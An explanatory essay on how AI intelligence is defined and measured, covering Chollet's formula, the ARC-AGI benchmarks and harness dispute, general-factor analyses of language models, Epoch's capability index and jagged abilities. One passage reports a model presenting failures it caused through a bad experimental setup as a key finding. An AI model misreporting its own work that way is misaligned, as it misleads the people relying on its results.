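Chollet doesn't count skill alone as intelligence, because developers can produce skill without it, for example by building knowledge of a task into a program. In the 1970s many researchers thought a computer would need general abilities, such as planning and learning, to play chess well, because people use them. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without them, and researchers learned little about human thinking from its success. A person's skill at chess is better evidence of intelligence, because nobody is born knowing the game. A good player must have learned it and could probably learn other things too.

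Another way is to use enormous amounts of training data. OpenAI trained its system Five on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the team video game Dota 2. Five beat top players, but within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to win. Chollet's extreme case is a program that stores a good move for each of a vast number of situations and, in a new situation, uses the move stored for the most similar one. With enough data, it could play any video game well while hardly generalising.

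Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure for someone who only wants a particular task done. But he objects to treating skill as evidence that a system could handle tasks its developers had not prepared it for.

### The formula

In simplified form, each task contributes this much to a system's intelligence:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of a good solution that the system contains before it starts. Experience is the amount of new and useful information it receives while practising, relative to the size of the solution. If a slow learner has to see the same thing twice, that information counts twice. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1, and is high when the test requires a lot that is in neither the system's starting state nor the simplest program that would have done perfectly during practice. Chollet averages the result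 over the different ways practice could go and over a chosen set of tasks, giving more weight to the tasks that matter more.

Suppose three programs end up playing a new game equally well, each with a skill of 1. The other numbers are also invented.

| Program | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A learns everything the first time | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 ÷ 1.0 = 0.60 |
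| B has to see everything twice | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 ÷ 1.8 = 0.33 |
| C contains the whole solution from the start | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ÷ 1.0 = 0 |

A spectator could not tell the finished programs apart by watching them play. But by Chollet's formula, A is nearly twice as intelligent as B, and C has no intelligence, though its programmer may be very intelligent.

Chollet defines these quantities using Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly, and they depend on the choice of reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's score does. For practical use, he recommends taking systems with similar priors and comparing how much experience each needs to reach a fixed level of skill on a fixed set of tasks.

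Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of one scale for every possible mind. People are good at finding short routes on a flat map and nearly helpless with four-dimensional shapes, so he considers human intelligence specialised and generality a matter of degree. He would therefore measure AI against people, on tasks that people can learn. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he later founded with Mike Knoop, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition includes a human reference point, which Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence lacks.

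### The grid puzzles

Chollet's original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, require no prior knowledge beyond the kinds that some developmental psychologists think people are born with, such as knowing that objects persist and that some have goals. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to make the shapes fall as if under gravity, or to remove all but the largest shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

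For years, language models did very badly. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), called this a "surprising and important step-function increase". ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format. People take about five minutes to solve each one, compared with thirty seconds for the first version. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

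By then it was hard to say how much of such a score came from learning a new rule on the spot. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), explains how developers could train a model to a high score, even by accident. A model can write new puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, until it has seen something close to almost any puzzle in the test. As evidence of such exposure, the paper quotes Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which called colour 3 green and colour 6 magenta. Those are the benchmark's colour codes, but the prompt had given the model only numbers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) likewise concluded that leading models' reasoning was still limited by the knowledge they had acquired in training.

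A very narrow system can also do well. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a small model trained from scratch, on ARC data alone, in about four hours on one chip. It solved 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, about 70 percentage points more than GPT-4o, but only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. A lead of 15 points over GPT-4o would once have looked like a step towards general intelligence.

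### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the aim. In one game, one key rotates a bucket, another dips or pours paint, and the aim is to reproduce a small picture in the top left corner. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and close resemblance to existing games. They published only 25 of the games and made the private ones harder and deliberately different.

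The foundation tested the games on more than 450 members of the public in San Francisco. Each person typically played about nine games in a 90-minute session, with one attempt at each. A game stayed in the set only if at least two people, usually out of about ten, completed every level. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people completed the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished one of these games, but only two of fourteen finished another.

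### Ten actions against a hundred

The score depends on how many actions a system needs, as well as on whether it succeeds. For each level that an AI system completes, the basic formula is:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and the AI system takes 100, the system scores (10 ÷ 100)² = 0.01, or 1%. A system that takes 20 actions scores 25%. ARC Prize squares the ratio so that a system can't score well by trying everything until something works. On the official leaderboard, the system that took 100 actions would get nothing for the level, because ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, to save money.

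Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth five fifteenths. A model that matches the human baseline on four levels and never finishes the fifth scores 67%. A model that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean a system solved half the games.

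The human baseline in March was the second-best of ten players. In April, soon after the launch, ARC Prize changed it to the median of those who completed the level, because a single lucky choice could make the second-best run hard to match. Suppose five people complete a level, in 8, 10, 14, 20 and 30 actions. An AI system that needs 20 actions scores (10 ÷ 20)² = 25% by the first baseline and (14 ÷ 20)² = 49% by the second. ARC Prize also let a system earn up to 115% on a level, so that very good play on one level could make up for slightly poor play on another. Together, the changes raised overall scores by about half a percentage point, so they explain almost none of what happened later in the year.

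The median covers only successful players and leaves out everyone who gave up or ran out of time. OpenAI estimates from the records of the public games that the average tester would have scored 48%. A full score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore well above what the average person would get.

### From below 1% to 100%

At the launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The table shows scores from the launch onwards. The headline scores from July onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. The last column shows scores in ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. In that column, the November scores and Gemini's score come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

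| Date in 2026 | Model | Headline score | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Four leading models | Below 1% | Below 1% |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 7.78% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% | Not listed separately |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 99.95% | 62.7% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 97.46% | 49.8% |
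| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.72% | 81.2% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 100.00% | 70.3% |

In the spring, models sometimes completed a level without understanding it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recordings of the two models' attempts. In one game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions on the wrong assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, but it kept clicking the targets and never recovered. GPT-5.5 often mistook games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Pong, and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply.

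Astra played very differently, writing itself notes in an improvised shorthand about where things were, what each control did and which moves should come next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in a run that let the model keep its reasoning between moves, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing far more exploration than people even after they could solve the games. It now says that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people when they understand how a game works.

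### The dispute over the harness

Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of private games, using two different harnesses. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes the model wrote in its reply. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the reasoning between moves and condenses the older parts of a long session.

Those two figures are the best results from each harness, so they understate how much the settings mattered. Users can also choose how much effort Astra puts into reasoning. In the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. In the Provider Adapter, its score never fell below 96.7%.

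OpenAI had made the case for the second arrangement before Astra came out. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), published in July, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders investigate GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. They found that the harness threw away the model's earlier thinking, so the model had to work out the game afresh at every move. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves. When they let the model keep its reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that these two settings better show how the model performs in practice, because ChatGPT uses them too.

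OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later found an even larger gap between the harnesses, so the choice of harness does affect the score.

ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard setup, without any company's special settings, to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder reports that the disagreement was partly about whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes. It has reported both kinds of score since September.

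The foundation has good reason to be wary of harnesses. Researchers at Duke University built one around a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The first result mostly reflects what the researchers knew about that kind of game. But this argument doesn't apply to keeping a model's reasoning, which gives the model no outside information about any game. Human testers could also remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter gives the fairer comparison with people.

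It is less clear which harness is fairer for comparing models. GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 when each can use the memory features its developer designed, but loses by eleven points when neither can. The standard harness gives every model the same conditions, but they are a greater handicap for models trained to rely on their earlier reasoning.

### Whether Astra meets the definition

In the spring, ARC Prize introduced its human data with the sentence "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human." Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented the benchmark as a warning system and reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. Astra then learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people who completed them. If learning new things as efficiently as a person is enough for AGI,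 Astra has a strong claim to it, at least when it can keep its reasoning.

But the foundation's definition requires the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, and the test covers only one kind. ARC Prize gives this as its reason for not calling Astra AGI, though it calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation. The games have a narrow scope, fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is complex and open-ended. A person who learns puzzle games quickly may still be slow to learn how to calm an angry customer or run a laboratory.

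The foundation held this view before the jump in scores. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer it hired for the project, had already told Push to Talk for its article *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that solving the benchmark wouldn't mean AGI had arrived, but that as long as the benchmark remained unsolved, people could be very confident that AGI hadn't arrived. On this view, the test can only rule AGI out. Even that is less certain than it seemed, because GPT-5.6's low score came partly from the harness. A system could in principle learn as well as a person and still fail if the harness kept deleting its reasoning.

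The definition is also incomplete until someone specifies how many kinds of skill count as "any". ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with genuinely new ideas. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target that requires new tests as AI improves. That is a sensible way to direct research, but it doesn't establish which results would be enough to meet the definition. ARC Prize could fix this by publishing a list of skills, with a human baseline for each, before anyone tests a system on them.

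A more radical response is that Astra did meet Chollet's definition, or nearly did, but that the definition leaves out something important. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Someone who agrees could argue that learning quickly and having new ideas are different abilities, and that Chollet defined only the first. The plan for ARC-AGI-4 lends this some support. Chollet could answer that invention is one more skill that people acquire, so his definition already covers it even if the test does not. He has also claimed only that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition of intelligence.

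"Efficiently" causes a more practical problem, because whether a system learns efficiently depends on which resource is measured. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions and ignores how much a system thinks between them. Astra's run at 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, about $342 a game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted. Chollet's 2019 paper mentions computing, time and energy as other resources a definition could include. Astra is more efficient than the median successful player in actions but far less efficient in money, and the foundation's definition of AGI doesn't specify which comparison to use.

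The evidence best supports the view that the test covers too little. Astra's result is strong evidence of efficient learning in one kind of task but weak evidence about the many skills that don't resemble a puzzle game.

### What is doing the learning

According to Musser, Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to consume the entire internet, or use vast computing power for the simplest query. It would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet it would learn and reason much better. ARC-AGI-3 can't detect whether a system falls short of this standard, because it starts counting at the first move of the game. The human testers also arrived with decades of experience, but none had read more than a tiny fraction of what a language model has.

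Chollet's formula supports Bach only in part. It counts prior knowledge only if it is relevant to the task, so what Astra has read about French history barely counts in a game about buckets of paint, but descriptions of thousands of video games would. General strategies for learning would not count, because Chollet regards them as part of intelligence itself, although he admits that the line between such strategies and ordinary knowledge is partly subjective. If training mainly taught Astra how to explore something unfamiliar, its efficiency in the games reflects intelligence as Chollet defines it. If OpenAI trained it on many games like these, which ARC Prize warned that developers might do, some of its score comes from prior knowledge of similar games. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra contains no evidence that OpenAI did so, but the score alone can't rule it out.

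The answer also depends on what counts as the learner. In his 2019 paper, Chollet describes an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games. He treats the training algorithm as the intelligent system and the finished network as its product, which has skill but no intelligence. By this reasoning, OpenAI's training process would be the learner in Astra's case, and a very inefficient one by Bach's standard. But Astra also learns after training. It begins each game without knowing the rules and works them out as it plays, which a finished chess program never has to do.

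The numbers that make up the model don't change during a game. Whatever Astra has learned about the game is in its notes, its record of past moves and the reasoning it carries forward, and the harness determines how much of this is kept. For anyone who defines intelligence as efficient learning, the harness's memory is therefore part of the system under test, more like a student's ability to remember the previous question than a calculator handed to the student. This is a stronger reason to follow Burnell and colleagues' advice to test the whole system than the fact that people use models that way.

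Other parts of a harness may deserve no such credit. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the company Tufa Labs led the ARC-AGI-3 competition in June with a small open model that played by writing and running Python programs. In December Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, ten points more than Astra had scored in the standard harness, though the two played different sets of private games. Tufa Labs built its system for this competition. In Chollet's terms, any strategies for such games that its engineers put into the harness are priors, which are better evidence of the engineers' intelligence than of the model's.

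The boundary between model and harness also moves. Outside researchers first prompted GPT-3 to reason step by step, and OpenAI later built that technique into o1. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from today's harnesses will also end up inside models. Any claim about how well a model learns therefore needs to include the harness it used. ARC Prize counts the test as beaten when a system matches human efficiency on average across the private games. GPT-6.2 Astra reached that level on the games it played with its reasoning preserved, but fell about thirty points short when its reasoning wasn't preserved.

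## Whether one number can stand for all of a system's abilities

A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would be much better evidence of general ability if skill at unfamiliar games correlated with skill at everything else. People's mental abilities do correlate to some extent, and psychologists have measured how closely. Several research groups have now run the same kind of analysis on AI models.

### The general factor in people

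In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, even when the subjects had little in common. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in almost every varied set of mental tests. They measure it with correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are near 0 when a person's score on one test is no guide to the same person's score on another. These are invented correlations among four tests:

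| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Memory | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

Spearman explained the correlations by proposing that every test draws on one common quantity, the general factor or *g*, and on something specific to that test. A test's correlation with *g* is called its loading. If *g* is all that the tests have in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for memory produce the whole table. For instance, the correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

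Factor analysis works in the other direction, from the correlations to the loadings. Here, 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81, which is the square of vocabulary's loading. A test's squared loading is also the share of the variance, or spread in people's scores, that *g* accounts for. This share is 81% for vocabulary, 36% for memory and 57.5% on average. Real correlations never fit this exactly, and in most human data the average share is somewhat under half.

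A factor of this size supports only rough guesses about untested abilities. Suppose a woman does better on vocabulary than 98% of people. With a correlation of 0.54 between vocabulary and memory, the best guess is that she has a better memory than about 86% of people. But around one in ten people with her vocabulary would have a below-average memory.

### The same factor among language models

To look for a general factor in AI, researchers analyse models' scores on benchmarks as they would people's scores on tests. A 2023 study led by Burnell did this with 29 language models and a collection of tests called HELM. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the average correlation between pairs of tests was 0.56. Burnell's team described the models' performance with three factors rather than one. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical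 Methodology* (2025) lists them as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who also co-wrote the definition of intelligence as success at novel goals, found a higher average correlation of 0.73. They fitted a model with one factor that affected every test and a second that covered reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The first factor, which they called artificial general ability, accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

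Later analyses mostly favour one factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* found that a single factor fitted the benchmark scores on a public leaderboard but left some correlations unexplained. Two benchmarks that both contain mathematics were more closely correlated than the general factor predicted. Once that factor was accounted for, models that did better on a test of common sense did worse on one that checks whether a model repeats popular falsehoods.

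*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) has the largest of the 2026 samples, with 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance in scores, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, but it used principal component analysis, which gives higher percentages than factor analysis because it doesn't set aside the variance specific to each test. The same paper found almost no correlation (0.04) between writing short programs and answering hard general knowledge questions, though a correlation in its table could be based on as few as five models.

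These percentages are higher than those for people, but a single label may not suit AI any better, because the samples differ. Psychologists usually compare people of similar ages, while a set of language models can include small and large ones from several generations. Among children aged five to twelve, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Similarly, a developer with more computing power and better data can improve a model's law, chemistry and programming together, even if those abilities have nothing else in common.

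The choice of benchmarks also matters. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its own 75% partly as a criticism of current testing, since ten benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together may be measuring much the same thing. An ability that developers rarely test can't lower the percentage. Seeing a scene from another person's position might lower it if tested more often, because Li and colleagues found that models got worse at this as they grew larger.

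### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress of AI, publishes the best-known attempt to rate models with one number. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks. A plain average would be unfair, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have taken all of them. The index therefore estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models at the same time, much as examiners do when different students sit different papers. In outline, it assumes that:

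expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* determines how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch looks for the values that best fit all the results together. Suppose *a* is 0.1 and there are two benchmarks:

| | Benchmark of difficulty 140 | Benchmark of difficulty 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with capability 150 | 73% | 27% |
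| Model with capability 170 | 95% | 73% |

A model tested only on the harder benchmark can still be placed on the scale, because other models' results show how hard that benchmark is. The units are arbitrary, so a score of 150 is neither an IQ nor a percentage of human ability.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an index score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By late October, Claude Opus 5.5 had joined Astra at the top, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on its release in November, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out later that month and roughly tied with it. The November issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026) listed the previous high as 169, for the same GPT-6 Astra that had scored 166 in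 September. An index score is an estimate that can change while the model stays the same, so it is safest to compare scores published at the same time.

Epoch also changed its method that month so that it could state how likely one model is to be better than another. By its calculation, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1.

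"More capable" here means more capable overall. Lee also gives separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. In September, Astra held the record in mathematics, at 170, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. A programmer who chose between them by overall score would have picked Astra, the weaker model at programming.

### Why a high correlation doesn't make abilities level

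Nobody can read off from a general factor whether one model's abilities are level with each other, or with a person's. Suppose three models and an average person take three tests, with these invented results:

| | Law exam | Programming | Following a hidden ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| Medium model | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Large model | 80 | 70 | 15 |
| Average person | 50 | 10 | 95 |

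Across the three models, every correlation is exactly 1, and one factor accounts for all of the variance. Yet the large model is far better than the person at law and programming and very bad at following the ball. The factor analysis doesn't show this because a correlation depends only on how each model compares with the average model on the same test, so it isn't affected by all three models being bad at the third test.

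The ECI has a similar limitation. If the scores in the earlier example were reversed, with 27% on the easier benchmark and 73% on the harder one, the model would still receive a capability of 150. The formula finds the best-fitting single value for any set of results, even when no single value describes them well.

Epoch has found such differences when testing models on its own work. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks taken from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results against the standards it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. They did equally well on these tasks even though their scores on the index were almost certainly different.

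In November Epoch tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of the index.

These are a few tasks from one workplace, so another employer might rank the models differently. The kind of mistake a model makes is more informative than its exact score. In the October study, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A junior researcher who could write the code for such an experiment would probably notice that the setup was at fault. Hong and colleagues also warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, since the criteria that models already meet may be the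 easy ones, and a manager would have sent back the work on every task.

### What jaggedness is, and where it may come from

Researchers call this kind of profile jagged. The word became common after a 2023 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which management consultants used AI for realistic tasks. The AI considerably improved their work on some tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that users often can't predict where errors will occur, and that a small change of wording can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one.

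An average hides how unevenly a system performs. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time on each of ten kinds of task, while another is always right on nine kinds and always wrong on the tenth. Both average 90%. If a firm knows which kind the second model fails at, it can hand over the other nine without checking the results. Otherwise it has to check everything, and gains much less from the model.

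*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes gaps in models' abilities to their training data. Models learn from what people wrote and did, but some mental functions that affect behaviour are hard to infer from it, such as metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) and cognitive flexibility. A published experiment, for instance, rarely records that its author suspected a problem with the setup and started again. This explanation would fit Astra's mistake with the pilot experiment, but it is hard to test because the paper's proposed remedy is to train models on large sets of brain data that don't yet exist. Developers' priorities are a simpler explanation for some of the gaps, since companies have put much work into programming and mathematics.

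Jaggedness also differs between models, even within one field. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) compares how well models generate ideas in general and in particular branches of science, and suggests combining models so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. Such a combination would be a new system with its own profile of abilities.

The gaps in the newest models are less obvious than a miscounted letter or an invented fact. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, tried Fable 5.2 before its release. It turned a small keyboard with a few lit keys into a games console with six games, from a single prompt and without public instructions. Mollick defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he calls the model "almost" AGI by that definition, because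 it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities as more uneven. He collected reports from users who said it had solved mathematical problems that other models could not, but he concluded that it has great difficulty working out what a user wants it to do. These are impressions from people who chose to comment, but they agree with Epoch's result that a model can be among the best on benchmarks and still lack judgement.

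### The case against a straight line

Talk of stages usually assumes a line from narrow AI, which does one thing well, through human-level AGI to superintelligence, which would exceed people at practically everything. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) rejects this linear picture. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many kinds of goal and environment, and no neutral way to list them or decide how much each should count. One formula could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula with different weights could give a very different answer.

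A benchmark from November 2026 shows how such choices affect an overall score. The research firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx from 206 tasks in the 11 domains where it expects advanced AI to matter most, and deliberately left out government and real estate. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, even though the model is bad at software engineering. An employer who mainly wanted software could reasonably weight the domains differently and rank another model first.

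Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI's "strange". An intelligence is more familiar the more it resembles a typical person's, in what it can do or how it does it. An octopus is stranger than a dog, and they consider AI stranger than either because it has a different architecture and did not evolve. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who pointed out that today's chatbots already exceed people in some ways. Developers would have to make them worse at those things to match a normal human. AI might therefore become superhuman at most things without ever having a human-like set of abilities, and anyone waiting for a human-like stage as a warning would not get one.

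If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, finding a trivial thing that Astra can't do, as Walsh expects, would not show that its general ability is low, and a high IQ score would not show that it is high. Image-recognition programs, for example, can mislabel a photograph after a change too slight for people to see. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, though some critics took the errors as proof that such programs understand nothing. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes from these that people lack general intelligence.

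That is right about a single failure, but it is less helpful for deciding how many failures would count against general intelligence. A theory that excused all of them would make "general intelligence" impossible to test. The paper says only that the range of goals and environments must be broad enough for the purpose at hand, which leaves the speaker to specify it.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim that a single scale would lose a great deal of information depends, as they acknowledge, on abilities being only weakly correlated. For people, they rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that humans have several separate intelligences, but a century of positive correlations between abilities is evidence against his view. For AI models, the correlations among common benchmarks are stronger still. One number therefore summarizes the differences among language models better than their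 argument suggests. Their argument is much stronger for comparisons between a model and a person, because the two differ in their relative strengths and weaknesses as well as in their overall level.

### Whether people are general

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, goes further and questions whether human intelligence is general at all. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, raises this question about the common definition of AGI as AI that can do everything a human can do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people can't detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and that few of their plans would work in the deep sea.

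LeCun and his co-authors conclude that AI should specialise. They propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also fill gaps where humans have no ability. The emphasis on learning helps because a system with uneven abilities today could qualify if it can acquire the missing skills. But applying the word "important" requires a list of tasks, just as "everything" did, and people would disagree about what belongs on it.

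Human limits are a good reason not to define AGI as the ability to do every conceivable task, but they are a weaker objection to most claims about an AI system's stage. For example, the claim that a system can do whatever an adult can do covers only the human range of abilities, which excludes some things other animals can do.

### Whether the gaps are closing

One reply is that jaggedness is temporary. ARC-AGI-3 was a well-known weak spot in March but had stopped being one by September. Mantell and Stewart report that, within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Epoch had to drop a chart-making task from its study because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

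Some labels can be true of a system even if its abilities are uneven. If its weakest ability on an agreed list reaches the human level, the system is at least human-level at everything on the list, even if it is a thousand times better at arithmetic than at planning a meal. Such a label depends on the lowest score, and rising averages are only indirect evidence about that score. But a label such as "high-school student" also implies an upper limit, so raising the weaker abilities to match the stronger ones would make it less accurate.

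It is harder to tell how many gaps remain, because people tend to discover them by using a system. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect some gaps to last as long as AI and human minds work differently. Somebody had turned most of the gaps that closed in 2026 into benchmarks, which give developers a target. Epoch's chart-making task is a partial exception because it came from ordinary work.

The other reply is that a single scale, though imperfect, is still useful for prediction. One factor accounts for three-quarters of the variance in a sample of 156 models, so a model's standing on nine benchmarks is a good guide to its standing on the tenth. If two models are 40 points apart on the ECI, the higher-scoring one will very probably be better at almost any task involving text. The index is least useful for choosing between models a few points apart, which is the choice most buyers of the leading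 models face.

Some forecasters go further and use ECI scores to extrapolate how long a task AI will be able to complete, measured by the time a person would need. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares these projections with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that they greatly overestimate the length of tasks AI can handle in real research. He also finds that between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than projected. He thinks this is because benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. Hong and colleagues likewise saw models at Epoch do better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at work that called for judgement.

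## Levels defined by rank among people and by work done

Stages for AI can be based on things other than childhood or school. In 2023, Google DeepMind published a scale that ranks AI systems against skilled adults. In 2024, OpenAI showed its staff a scale based on the kinds of work a system can do.

### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems on two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

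| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
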